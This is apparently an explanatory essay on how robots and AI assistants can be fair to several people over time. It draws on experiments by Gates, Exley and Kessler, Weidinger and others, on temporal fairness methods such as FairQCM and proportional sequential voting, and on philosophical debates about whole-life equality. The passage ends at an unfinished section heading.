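- Veil of ignorance: the participant is one of the two guests but doesn't know which. The name comes from Rawls, who used the idea for choosing principles of justice.

To infer which rule a participant was following, Gates and colleagues scored every drink under each of the four rules and divided by the best score in the table. The maximin scores in the hotel example become 0.6, 1, 0.8 and 0.4. They then assumed that the participant picks drink o with probability

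P(o) = exp(Σ_q θ_q F_q(o)) / Σⱼ exp(Σ_q θ_q F_q(j)),

where F_q(o) is the drink's score under rule q, θ_q is the weight the participant gives to that rule, and j runs over the four drinks. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer finds the weights that make the participant's 20 choices most probable, and the rule with the largest weight counts as the best description of that person. The table gives the share of participants whom each rule described best.

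| Version | Participants | Maximin | Maxsum | Maximax | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 36 | **83%** | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Robot | 35 | **63%** | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Robot, friends | 35 | **83%** | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Robot, strangers | 34 | **71%** | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Veil of ignorance | 33 | **48%** | 18% | 27% | 6% |

The results are weak evidence that people want a robot to care less about the worst-off guest than a human manager would. Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between the five versions, although groups this small could miss a moderate one. The gap between 83 and 63 percent comes down to about seven people, and the share for the robot was also 83 percent when its guests were friends. Across the three robot versions it was 72 percent.

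Participants behind the veil moved further from maximin. When Gates and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to that whole group, maximin got 0.52 and maxsum 0.48, whereas maximin got all the weight in each of the other four versions. People who chose for others tended to explain their choices with words like "fair" and "balanced", while people behind the veil seemed to think more about gifts and gambles. One wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy". Nobody's pay depended on the drink, so they risked no money by gambling.

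The percentages show which of the four rules fits best, but not how closely anyone follows it. Because the weights can't add up to more than 1, the formula gives even a participant with all the weight on maximin only a 33 percent chance of picking the second cup in the hotel example. Someone who always follows maximin can therefore end up with the same weights as someone who usually does.

A better measure of closeness is how well the weights predict new choices. Gates and colleagues used the average weights from half the participants on half the tables to predict what the other participants chose on the remaining tables. The predictions were right 73 percent of the time for the human manager, 66 percent for the robot and 60 percent behind the veil. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

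### Choosing several drinks

In the second experiment, 24 new participants saw each table twice and another 21 saw each table three times. After each choice, the participants read that the guests had finished their drinks and that they could now put out another. They could scroll down to see how many drinks they would be serving, and go back to change earlier choices for the same guests.

Gates and colleagues first analysed these choices one drink at a time, as the stepwise rule does. They then treated the whole series as one choice among all possible combinations (10 for two drinks and 20 for three) and scored each combination by the guests' totals.

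The third experiment turned the combinations into single choices. Each table now had six options, and each option was the sum of two or three drinks from the second experiment. The two-drink version had 31 participants and the three-drink version had 29.

| Share of participants whom maximin described best | Two drinks | Three drinks |
|---|---|---|
| First drink alone | 58% | 62% |
| Second drink alone | 46% | 38% |
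| Third drink alone | – | 48% |
| Totals for the series | **87%** | **71%** |
| Totals shown directly (third experiment) | **90%** | **83%** |

Gates and colleagues concluded that people consider the whole series and apply maximin to the totals. The results do count against the stepwise rule. If participants had repeated the drink they thought fairest, maximin should have described each drink about as well as it did in the first experiment, where it was the best description of 83 percent of human managers. Their second drinks also differed significantly from the single-drink choices in 12 of the 20 tables when they served two drinks, and in 15 of 20 when they served three. Gates and colleagues raise the possibility that some of this difference arose because participants felt they should vary their answers when the same question came up again.

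### Planning, or making up for the last drink

It is less clear that participants looked ahead. The 87 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems because a participant can score well on totals without planning. Gates and colleagues point out that in the hotel example, serving the second cup twice ties for second-best pair. If we apply the model's formula to this table, maximin on totals is a better fit than the other three rules for a person who serves this way, even though that person may never have thought about totals.

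The running-total rule scores just as well here, because it leads to the other pair in that tie. Gates and colleagues describe participants as acting as if they kept a running total. Someone can do that by correcting the imbalance from the last drink, without thinking about the next one.

The first drink is more informative, because a person who only corrects imbalances has nothing to correct yet. With two drinks to serve, participants' first choices differed significantly from single-drink choices in 7 of the 20 tables, compared with about one expected by chance. When Gates and colleagues fitted one set of weights to these first choices, maxsum received all the weight. Planning could explain this, since a planner in the hotel example starts with the third or fourth cup, and both have larger totals than the second.

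When participants had three drinks to serve, their first choices didn't differ significantly from single-drink choices in any of the 17 tables that Gates and colleagues could compare. This fits better with people starting with the fairest drink and correcting afterwards than with planning ahead. But a planner might make the same first choice, because the best three cups in the hotel example are the second, third and fourth, in any order. Participants could also change their answers, so the "first" choice may not be the one they made first.

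A clearer test would use drinks such as (5,5), (12,1) and (1,11). A participant following either the stepwise or the running-total rule would serve (5,5) twice, giving each person a total of 10. A planner would serve the other two drinks, giving the worse-off person 12. Gates and colleagues reported how well each rule fitted all 20 tables together, so their percentages can't show whether participants chose differently in tables like this one.

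The model also predicted the series of drinks poorly. For two drinks, it picked the right combination 39 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing. For three, it was right only 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by guessing. Gates and colleagues attribute this to the number of combinations and the mental arithmetic, and the third experiment supports their explanation. When participants could see the sums and had only six options, the model's predictions for three drinks were right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by guessing.

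Still, participants in the third experiment saw only a total for each guest, not the individual drinks that made it up. People who believe that a good day can't make up for a bad one could have chosen the same options. The experiment shows that people like a high minimum when they see totals, but not that they think totals are what matters.

Language models are also better at choosing a fair result than at constructing one. Khanna (2026), in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, summarises experiments in which models divided goods among people whose valuations they knew. The models rarely produced perfectly equal allocations, but tended to pick them from a list. They also struggled when the instructions required equality, so the difficulty seems to lie in the calculation. Newer models may calculate better. The experiments covered only one-off allocations, so they don't show whether a language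 model would plan a fair series of them.

### Fairness in only part of the total

A much larger set of experiments suggests that people often ignore totals. *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed* (Exley and Kessler, 2018) reports more than 81,000 decisions from over 3,300 people. In the main experiment, 400 participants decided how to take money from two others, who each held small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents.

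Suppose one person has 140 small and 70 large tokens, and another has 100 small and 70 large. The first person is 40 cents richer. The participant must take a total of 80 cents from them, and can take 60 cents from the richer person and 20 from the poorer, 40 from each, or 20 from the richer and 60 from the poorer. The first option leaves both people with $2.20, and because the total taken is fixed, it is also the maximin choice.

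Participants chose differently depending on the kind of token they were taking, even though the kind of token makes no difference to what people end up with. When they were taking small tokens, 66 percent picked the option that left the two people with equal money and equal numbers of small tokens. When they were taking large tokens, which the two people held in equal numbers, only 47 percent picked the option that equalized the money. Another 47 percent took the same number from each person, which kept the large tokens equal but left one person 40 cents richer.

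Exley and Kessler use "narrow equity" to mean equality in the part of the payoff that the decision is about. When narrow equity conflicted with equal total payoffs, participants chose narrow equity in 28 to 48 percent of decisions. The higher figure comes from cases where the same option also took equal amounts from both people, so some participants may have chosen it for that reason.

Confusion doesn't seem to explain the effect. Participants had to answer questions about the payments correctly before they could start. The effect persisted among people who passed an extra test on converting tokens into money, and when the tokens were worth five times as much. Exley and Kessler also found it when participants allocated money and time (how much of a dull counting task each person had to do). Participants were more likely to choose narrow equity for time than for money. In the journal version,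 also titled *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed*, Exley and Kessler (2024) extended the work to decisions about tax.

A robot that equalises tonight's enjoyment and ignores last night's would be making the same kind of choice. The participants who served drinks, however, seemed to care about totals, and a difference in control may explain why. Exley and Kessler's participants could change only one of the two kinds of token, and Exley and Kessler suggest that people may apply fairness to whatever they can easily control. In the drinks experiment, participants controlled every drink and could change the earlier ones.

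If that explanation is right, people may pay less attention to totals when nobody can change last night's drink, as in a real hotel. Neither experiment tested this. The drinks task is closer to what a robot would do, but only 45 people made repeated choices in it, so conclusions should rely heavily on the evidence from the tokens.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Participants in both sets of experiments chose particular actions, but a designer usually has to choose a principle that will govern many actions. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 people to see which principle participants would choose for an AI assistant.

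Each participant harvested trees for a bonus alongside three other players, which were computer programs that most participants believed were people. Some of the four players had fields with many trees and some had fields with few. The assistant could either help the players who started with the fewest trees or harvest as many trees as possible by helping the players with the densest fields. Some participants chose which principle the assistant would follow before they knew which field they would get, and others chose after they knew.

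In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. In three other studies, the odds were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high. The fifth study labeled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, and it found no significant effect, so the effect seems to depend partly on words such as "disadvantaged".

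Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. Some had originally chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had made that choice behind the veil kept it, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil and would now lose money by it, only 29 percent kept their choice.

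The veil seems to have opposite effects in the two sets of experiments, since it made participants less likely to follow maximin when choosing drinks. The different comparison groups explain much of this. Weidinger and colleagues compared people behind the veil with people who knew what they stood to gain, while Gates and colleagues compared them with managers who had nothing to gain. It would make sense for people behind the veil to be more concerned for the worst-off than people with a known interest, and less concerned than people with nothing to gain.

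Weidinger and colleagues' results support giving priority to the worst-off, but they don't show how far ahead an assistant should plan. The principle favoured the players who were most disadvantaged "at the start of the round", and participants chose it for a single round. It doesn't specify whether earlier rounds count, for example when the same player has already received help ten times.

### From what people choose to what a robot should do

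A designer might use these experiments to argue that a robot should plan for the highest floor. The argument needs four premises:

1. People choose the series of actions that gives the worst-off person the highest total.
2. Their choices reflect what they think should be done, and not the way an experimenter presented the options.
3. They would choose in the same way in the situations a real robot will face.
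4. A robot that serves several people should do what most people think it should do.

The evidence for the claim about series is weak, because it comes from so few people and doesn't separate planning from keeping a running total. A designer could argue that we should go by what people choose when they can see the totals, since a robot can do the arithmetic that people don't have the patience for. That is reasonable if people already agree that totals are what matters, but this was an assumption in the third experiment.

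How an experimenter presents the options affects some choices. Changing the kind of token moved 19 percent of Exley and Kessler's participants away from equal totals, and removing the descriptions eliminated the effect of Weidinger and colleagues' veil. A robot that learned by imitating people would copy these effects. The designer could filter them out as mistakes, but deciding which choices are mistakes takes some view of what fairness requires, and the designer can't get that view from the choices alone.

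Real situations will also differ from the drinks experiments, which had two recipients, no losses and no extreme trade-offs. Most of us might serve (5,5) rather than (4,8), but nobody in the experiments had to choose between (5,5) and something like (4,80). Gates and colleagues also discuss an older study by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, whose participants divided fruit between two people. When the people needed the fruit for its vitamins, 82 percent of participants chose the maximin division. When it was only a matter of taste, 28 percent chose maximin and 35 percent chose maxsum.

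Enjoying a drink is also a matter of taste, so the two studies appear to conflict. Gates and colleagues think the results may differ because fruit given to one person can't go to the other, while both guests get the same drink. If so, the public could support maximin less when the robot is dividing up lemons than when it is mixing one drink for everyone.

No survey can establish the last premise, because it is about morality. Gates and colleagues say it isn't clear that decision-makers should automatically copy people's intuitions, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can't settle the question. A majority can be wrong about what is fair. The answer also depends on whom the designer asks. Maximin described 83 percent of the people who acted as a human manager but only 48 percent of those who imagined being one of the guests, who have to drink the result.

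Weidinger and colleagues argue that people should be consulted because a society with many moral views needs a fair way to choose principles for AI, and developers shouldn't simply impose their own. Their argument supports a weaker premise, that public judgement is one good reason among others for choosing a design. A designer who accepts this premise could make planning for the highest floor the robot's default and let the guests change it. Two guests who would rather have a fair drink every evening could then tell the robot so.

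## Over what stretch of time fairness is judged

Guests who want the robot to plan for the highest floor still have to settle when to measure it. Over three evenings, the best plan serves the second cup (5 for A, 8 for B), the third (4 and 11) and the fourth (12 and 2) once each. Both guests end with 21 in any order, but the order changes how they fare on the way:

| Order of cups | Lower total after evening 1 | After evening 2 | After evening 3 | Largest gap between the guests |
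|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, fourth, third | 5 | 10 | 21 | 7 |
| Second, third, fourth | 5 | 9 | 21 | 10 |
| Third, fourth, second | 4 | 13 | 21 | 7 |
| Third, second, fourth | 4 | 9 | 21 | 10 |
| Fourth, third, second | 2 | 13 | 21 | 10 |
| Fourth, second, third | 2 | 10 | 21 | 10 |

The six orders are equal if we compare only the final totals. If we also compare the totals after the first evening, starting with the second cup is best. But then the lower total after two evenings is at most 10, when a different start would allow 13, so no order is best on every evening.

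### When to check

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) shows why fairness can depend on what happens before a plan ends. In its example, two countries share 80,000 doses of vaccine. Under one plan, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B gets the same. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 doses a month for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, but under the first, B has no vaccine until the third month.

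Alamdari and colleagues score a sequence of decisions with three functions. A status function U turns the history so far into a list with one number per person, such as what each has received. A filter picks the moments at which to check. An aggregation function W combines the lists from those moments into one score:

score = W(U(τ₁), U(τ₂), …, U(τₖ)),

where τ₁ to τₖ are the histories up to each of the k checks. The choice of moments gives four kinds of fairness:

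- Long-term fairness depends only on the final status.
- Anytime fairness depends on the status after every step.
- Periodic fairness depends on the status at regular intervals, such as every seventh evening.
- Bounded fairness depends on the status whenever some condition holds, for example each time the robot has handed out another dozen doughnuts.

The doughnuts come from Alamdari and colleagues' main example, in which someone must give 24 doughnuts to three children, one at a time. Giving each child eight is fair when judged at the end. The children can't have equal numbers at every moment, because one of them has to get the first doughnut, but they can after each dozen, with four each and then eight each.

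A limit on how far apart people's totals may get is a separate requirement, which "bounded" does not imply. The children can take turns getting doughnuts, so their totals never differ by more than one. With the cups, only two of the six orders keep the gap between the guests' totals within 7, and none keeps it within 5. To meet a limit of 5, the robot would have to serve the first cup at least once. The floor would then fall from 21 to 14 or less, so a tight limit on the gap can reduce the worst-off guest's total by a third.

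The best order also depends on how the robot combines the checks. If it adds up the lower totals from all three evenings, the best order is the third cup, then the fourth, then the second, which scores 38. If it goes by the worst moment, only the first evening matters, because totals only grow. The robot will then start with the second cup, and the later drinks won't affect the score. Regular checks can also miss the end of a stay. If the robot checks every two evenings during a three-evening stay, the third evening's drink doesn't count.

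In these definitions the status usually covers everything since the start. A hotel manager might prefer to wipe the slate clean after each check and judge each period by itself. For a stay of six evenings, the robot's best plan under that arrangement gives these floors:

| Length of each period | A's total | B's total | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evening | 30 | 48 | 30 |
| Two evenings | 48 | 39 | 39 |
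| Three evenings | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Six evenings | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Judging fairness one evening at a time gives the stepwise rule, and judging it once over all six evenings gives the look-ahead rule. With two-evening periods, B finishes each period 3 behind, and the robot never makes up the difference. Merging two neighbouring periods can never lower the best possible floor, because the robot can still serve what it would have served in each.

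Some unfairness only shows up if we keep track of who was ahead. Alamdari and colleagues measure how person i stands at time t by Uᵢ minus the average of everyone's U, and they add up these differences over time. If the children always take turns in the order A, B, C, each round adds 1 to A's sum, leaves B's unchanged and subtracts 1 from C's, because A always gets his doughnut first and C always gets his last. After eight rounds A is at +8 and C at −8, even though each child has eight doughnuts. Reversing the order in every second round brings all three sums back to zero after every two rounds.

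### What the robot has to remember

Judging fairness over several evenings requires a record of who has had what. Suppose the robot plans for two evenings and serves the third cup first, intending to serve the fourth cup next so that the guests finish with totals of 16 and 13. On the second evening it has no record of the first, so it applies maximin only to the one remaining drink. It serves the second cup, and the guests finish with 9 and 19. The lower total is now 9, whereas it would have been 10 with a robot that never planned ahead.

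The loss grows with the length of the stay. The order of the drinks doesn't affect the final totals, so a robot that replans each evening without remembering earlier ones can always put the third cup first and leave the fourth for later. On a six-evening stay, it would serve the third cup five times and the second cup once. A would get 25, compared with 30 under the stepwise rule and 42 from a planner that remembers. Chance can also upset a plan halfway through, but in this example forgetting alone is enough to cause the loss.

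A Markov decision process invites this mistake if its state leaves out what each guest has already had. Alamdari and colleagues call fairness over time "non-Markovian", meaning that it depends on history. Their remedy is to add a memory m to the state and update it after every step:

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where aₜ is the action and sₜ₊₁ the situation it leads to. They proved that a finite memory can keep track of people's status if and only if two conditions hold. The status can take only finitely many values, and a machine with finitely many internal states could read the history and work out which value applies. A total that can grow forever fails the test, but over a stay of known length the robot can simply store the totals.

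How much the robot must remember depends on the fairness rule. If it hands out 24 doughnuts to three children, there are 2,925 possible sets of running totals. A robot that serves the children in turn needs to remember only whose turn it is. Under maximin, it needs only the differences between the children's totals, because adding the same amount to every total doesn't change which option is best. The Nash product depends on the totals themselves, so the differences may not be enough.

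A robot with a larger memory takes longer to train, because it has to learn what to do for every combination of situation and memory. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, learns more from each experience. When a customer takes a doughnut, it records what happened and also calculates what the memory and the score would have been if the earlier totals had been different. It can do this without further trials because the rule for updating the memory is known.

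The tests of FairQCM used two simulations. In a doughnut shop with five customers, each customer was at the counter 80 percent of the time, and a doughnut given to someone absent went to waste. In a lending simulation, a bank had to make a profit of at least 10 percent while giving similar numbers of loans to two groups. FairQCM scored higher for fairness than the other learning methods in both simulations, and every method in the lending simulation made the required profit. The simulations were small (the bank had four applicants), and every learner had some form of memory. In each simulation, one of the other methods had the same memory as FairQCM, so the results are better evidence of how much the extra training examples help than of how much forgetting hurts.

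### Whole lives or parts of lives

Moral philosophers disagree about whether fairness should be judged over a whole lifetime. Thomas Nagel held that equality concerns how good people's lives are likely to be as a whole. *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) describes this as the standard view. In 1989, Dennis McKerlie objected that this view ignores any inequality, however severe, that cancels out over a lifetime.

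Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, imagines that God has two equally deserving servants. For forty years one enjoys every blessing while the other is wretched, and for the next forty they swap positions. Their lives are equally good overall, but Temkin thinks this doesn't answer the complaint that God treated them unequally. He also rejects a caste system in which everyone spends time in every caste and all lives are equally good overall.

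Inequality may not be what makes these cases objectionable. Forty years of misery would be terrible even if everyone shared them. A happy second half may not make up for them either, in which case the lives aren't equally good. Galanis and Veneziani discuss the related objection that such cases may only seem unequal because they damage solidarity, or because people gain less from extra benefits when they already have plenty. The complaint is also weaker when the stakes are low. Few guests would object to a poor drink on Monday if they knew a very good one was coming on Tuesday.

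If the whole-life view is wrong, we could instead compare people's situations at the same time, which McKerlie called the simultaneous segments view. The robot would then have to be fair each evening. If fairness means equality, it should serve the first cup (3 and 4) every time, although both guests would prefer the second. If fairness means giving priority to whoever is badly off, regardless of the gap between people, it can serve the second cup every time, as it does under the stepwise rule. McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, argues that concern for people at particular times is easier to defend as priority than as equality. One possible reason is that equality can require an option everyone likes less, as it does with the cups.

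Comparing people only at the same time has a serious drawback. Galanis and Veneziani divide lives into four stages and consider two pairs of lives:

| | One person | The other person | Lifetime totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| They swap places | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 20 and 20 |
| They never swap | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 40 and 0 |

The gap is 10 at every stage in both pairs. Adding up the gaps makes the two pairs equally unequal, but most people would think it far worse never to swap. A robot that adds up inequality in this way has no reason to make up for A's bad night by favouring him the next. It also counts no inequality between people who are never present together. The three guests in the lemon example stayed on different days, so on this view it was not unfair to give them six lemons, three and none.

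Galanis and Veneziani prefer to compare corresponding stages of life, such as one person's youth with another's. An equal society would then give everyone the same pattern of welfare over their lives. Its young people could be happy and its old people miserable, as long as every generation went through both. A hotel could apply the idea by treating each guest's first evening alike, whichever day he arrives. But the robot can't give the same pattern to two guests who have opposite tastes and share every drink.

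*Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003), by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, proposes comparing two people's best stages with each other, then their second-best stages, and so on. By this measure, the two people who swap places are perfectly equal. The two-evening plan also does fairly well, since A's evenings are worth 12 and 4 and B's 11 and 2. Galanis and Veneziani find the moral basis for this comparison unclear.

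Huemer (2003), in *Non-Egalitarianism*, uses the conflict between these views to argue that equality doesn't matter in itself. The core of the argument needs only two people and two days:

1. If both people get 5 on both days, this is just as good as swapping places, with 10 and 0 for one and 0 and 10 for the other, because it doesn't matter how one person's welfare is spread over his own life.
2. Swapping places is just as good as never swapping, with 10 and 10 for one and 0 and 0 for the other, because each day contains the same inequality in both cases.
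3. So equal lives are no better than completely unequal ones with the same total.

Anyone who cares about totals can reject the second step, which assumes that the value of two days is the sum of the values of each day taken alone. Maximin on totals compares the smallest total anyone receives, which is 10 with swapping and 0 without, even though the worst-off person on each day gets 0 either way. This difference between the smallest total and the sum of the minimums is also what made planning worthwhile.

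Temkin concludes that each of the main ways of comparing lives is plausible in some cases and implausible in others. A designer who agrees can still use totals for some things. People soon forget drinks, so it seems reasonable to compare how many each person gets over the whole stay. But if a robot giving pain relief left one patient in agony this week and the other next week, their equal totals wouldn't justify it.

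A robot can combine the views by planning for the highest final floor while guaranteeing everyone a minimum each evening, but too high a minimum can remove the entire benefit of planning. In the hotel, a guarantee of 2 leaves the best floor for two evenings at 13. A guarantee of 3 rules out the fourth cup, and without that cup A can never get more than 5 an evening. The best floor then drops to 10, the same as without planning.

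Nagel's view, taken literally, would also require the robot to consider guests' lives beyond the drinks it serves, so a guest who has had a hard life would have a claim to his favourite cup every evening. A hotel robot has neither the information nor the authority to judge how hard someone's life has been. In practice, "whole life" has to mean all of someone's dealings with the robot, which is already a compromise of Nagel's view.

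### Guests who arrive late or leave early

Totals are harder to compare when people stay for different lengths of time. Suppose A stays for four evenings and B joins him for the last two. While A is alone, the robot serves him the fourth cup, which is his favourite, so he has 24 when B arrives. What the robot should serve next depends on how it compares them:

| What the robot compares | Cups for the last two evenings | A gains | B gains |
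|---|---|---|---|
| Totals since each guest arrived | Third and third | 8 | 22 |
| Average per evening of each guest's stay | Second and third | 9 | 19 |
| Totals since B arrived | Third and fourth | 16 | 13 |

If the robot compares totals since each guest arrived, A's early drinks count against him even though they took nothing from B. Starting afresh when B arrives avoids this and seems the fairest choice here. It would be less fair if A's early drinks had used up lemons that B wanted. Comparing corresponding stages leads to the third cup on both evenings, because A got 12 on each of his first two evenings and 11 is the closest the robot can come to that for B.

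Simultaneous comparisons are especially sensitive to when people arrive. Galanis and Veneziani point out that if everyone's welfare rises in the same way over their lives, people born on the same day are always equal. If one person is born a little later, there is an inequality at every moment, even though his life is exactly like the others'.

A guest who leaves early should get his fair share before he goes. If B will leave after the first evening and A after the second, the robot should serve the third cup and then the fourth, which gives B 11 and A 16. In the opposite order, B would leave with 2. When nobody knows how long the guests will stay, or the robot may stop early, it is riskier to choose a serving order that leaves one guest far behind for several evenings.

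### How long the past should count

Ignoring the past preserves old inequalities, which is a reason to keep a permanent record. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lecturers, one of whom has taught 8.5 courses over four semesters and the other 3.5. If the university splits three new courses equally every semester, the gap of five courses never closes. If it considers past teaching loads, it can give the second lecturer all three courses in the next semester and 2.5 in the one after, and both will have taught nine.

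Planning ahead helps here as well. Suppose the first lecturer can't teach in the second of those semesters. A university that keeps a running total still gives all three courses in the first semester to the second lecturer. He then has to teach all three in the second semester too, so he ends up with 9.5 courses and his colleague with 8.5. If the university plans ahead, the first lecturer teaches half a course in the first semester and both end up with 9.

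Torres and colleagues measure fairness as 1 minus the ratio of the gap to the total number of courses. This measure rises to about 0.9 after ten semesters of equal splits because the total keeps growing, even though the gap is still 5 and the first lecturer has had no relief.

Torres and colleagues also let older semesters count for less. A course taught Δ semesters ago counts as γ^Δ of a course, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, the measure reaches 0.99 after five semesters of equal splits, and if γ is 0.9, it takes 26. Again, the university has not made up for the earlier imbalance. They justify the discount by saying that people tend to give more weight to recent events, but this doesn't show that old claims are weaker. Better reasons might be that old records are unreliable or that circumstances have changed too much for a fair comparison.

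Fading can also make the robot abandon a plan. If the robot served the third cup last night and counts last night's utilities at γ of their value, it compares 11γ + 2 for the fourth cup with 4γ + 5 for the second. It completes the plan only if γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that, it serves the second cup, like the robot that forgot everything.

A robot that discounts later benefits may judge two people unequal because one received the same benefit later. Suppose it gives A a treat worth 10 today and B the same treat tomorrow, with a discount factor of 0.9. Their discounted totals are 10 and 9, so B counts as worse off, and the robot may try to compensate him. That makes sense if waiting actually leaves B worse off. But if the designer added the discount only to keep totals over an endless future finite, the lower total doesn't show that B is worse off.

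Whether discounting future benefits hurts or helps the later guest depends on the rule. Suppose A arrives on Monday and C on Friday, the robot has nine lemons to divide between them, and Friday's benefits count for half. Under maxsum, the robot gives A six lemons, the most he can use, and leaves three for C. Under maximin, it gives A three and C six, because C's six count as only three. Torres and colleagues discount the future to reflect uncertain forecasts, which gives a designer at least some evidence for choosing the size of the discount.

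### Taking turns

People often deal with conflicting tastes by taking turns, without measuring anyone's enjoyment. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) uses the term "temporal pluralism" for a system that reflects different people's values at different times. In its example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends who often eat together. The assistant counts how often each friend has gone to their preferred kind of restaurant, records the counts after every ten dinners, and multiplies all the recorded counts together.

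A drawback of multiplying is that if one friend has a count of zero at the first check, the whole product stays zero, so the assistant cannot raise its score by treating anyone better afterwards. Klassen and colleagues leave open which scoring method is best.

A robot can also aim to satisfy each person a fair fraction of the time. A lottery can do this on average, but if five friends each have a one-in-five chance of choosing each dinner, each friend has an 11 percent chance of choosing none of the first ten, whereas taking turns would give everyone exactly two.

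Taking turns becomes complicated when people form overlapping groups and the options keep changing. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies this as a series of votes. In each round, voters mark the options they approve, and a voter's utility is the number of rounds won by an option he approved. If the most popular option always wins, a fixed group of 51 percent can get its way in every round. Chandak and colleagues instead look for rules that give a group of α percent influence over about α percent of the decisions.

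Their strongest guarantee is extended justified representation, or EJR. A group agrees in a round if there is an option that every member approves. If there are n voters and a group that agrees in k rounds has at least ℓ · n/k members, at least one member must approve ℓ or more of the decisions. With four voters and eight rounds, this means that if two voters always agree, at least one of them must approve four or more decisions. If they agree in only six rounds, the minimum is three.

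Proportional justified representation, or PJR, is a weaker requirement. It requires ℓ decisions that somebody in the group approves, and that person can change from round to round. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, two voters both approve option a in all eight rounds, but four of the decisions go to options that only one of them approves. Each voter approves just two decisions, but together they have the four that PJR requires.

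How much a voting rule can guarantee depends on what it can take into account in advance:

| Voting rule | Known in advance | PJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | Number of rounds | Only for groups that agree in every round | Only for groups that agree in every round |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Every vote in every round | Yes | Yes |

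Sequential Phragmén keeps a running total of each person's load. Each decision adds a load of 1, which its supporters share, and the rule picks the option that keeps the highest total as low as possible. Suppose three of five friends always want the cinema and two always want the park. A first trip to the cinema gives each of its supporters a load of 1/3. A second would bring them to 2/3, while a trip to the park would give its supporters only 1/2 each, so the park is next. After five outings, the friends have been to the cinema three times and the park twice.

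Proportional Approval Voting scores each possible series of decisions as a whole. It gives a voter 1 point for the first decision he approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and picks the series with the most points. For the five friends, it also chooses three trips to the cinema and two to the park. Looking ahead matters in harder cases. Chandak and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can guarantee EJR if it uses only the number of rounds and the votes so far.

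The researchers also tested their rules on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) describes how they trained a separate model of preferences for each country and let the models vote. A single model trained on everyone's answers behaved much like majority rule, producing more inequality between countries than the proportional rules did and only slightly higher average utility.

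Proportional voting differs from maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. If nine friends want the cinema and one wants the park for ten outings, a proportional rule sends them to the park once, while maximin sends them to each place five times. A robot that serves a group needs a rule for whether a larger faction should get its way more often. Chandak and colleagues also assume that the voters stay the same throughout, so their guarantees don't cover a friend who joins halfway.

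A fixed rule can sometimes share influence fairly without remembering past decisions, if it faces a wide enough variety of them. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study rules that rank batches of items by giving each feature a fixed weight. If 60 percent of people want one set of weights and 40 percent want exactly the opposite, averaging the weights gives a rule that always sides with the majority. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as a direction and choose the one that minimises the average squared angle to the directions people want. Here that direction is 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the items' features are spread evenly in all directions, the rule agrees with the majority on how to order 60 percent of pairs of items and with the minority on the other 40 percent.

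This method provably gives every group at least its proportional share in the long run, as long as the features are spread evenly. No fixed rule of this kind can always do the same when each batch is judged by its worst-treated group, because different groups may do badly in different batches. The shortfall shrinks quickly as the batches get larger.

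## Chance, re-planning and keeping to a plan

Guests can take turns only when there are several things to share. Suppose the hotel has one spare concert ticket, and both A and B want it. Going to the concert is worth 1 to either guest, and staying behind is worth 0. The robot can't split the ticket, so one guest will end up with nothing, but it can toss a coin to give each an equal chance.

Whether the toss is fair depends on when we judge it. Ex ante fairness concerns the shares people can expect before the outcome is known. The toss is perfectly fair ex ante, because each guest expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Ex post fairness concerns what people actually receive. The toss is no fairer ex post than handing the ticket straight to A, because one guest gets 1 and the other gets 0 either way.

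Maximin therefore has two versions. Ex ante maximin picks the plan with the largest minᵢ E[Uᵢ], and ex post maximin picks the plan with the largest E[minᵢ Uᵢ], where Uᵢ is person i's final total and E is again the average over chance. The toss scores 0.5 ex ante and 0 ex post.

Two plans can give people the same expected shares but differ in how equal the actual outcomes are. Suppose a robot has two tickets, for different concerts, to divide between two guests. It could give one to each guest or toss a separate coin for each ticket. Each guest expects one ticket under either plan, but with the coin tosses, half the time one guest gets both tickets and the other gets none. Ex ante maximin therefore ranks the plans equal, while ex post maximin scores the first 1 and the second 0.5.

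### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

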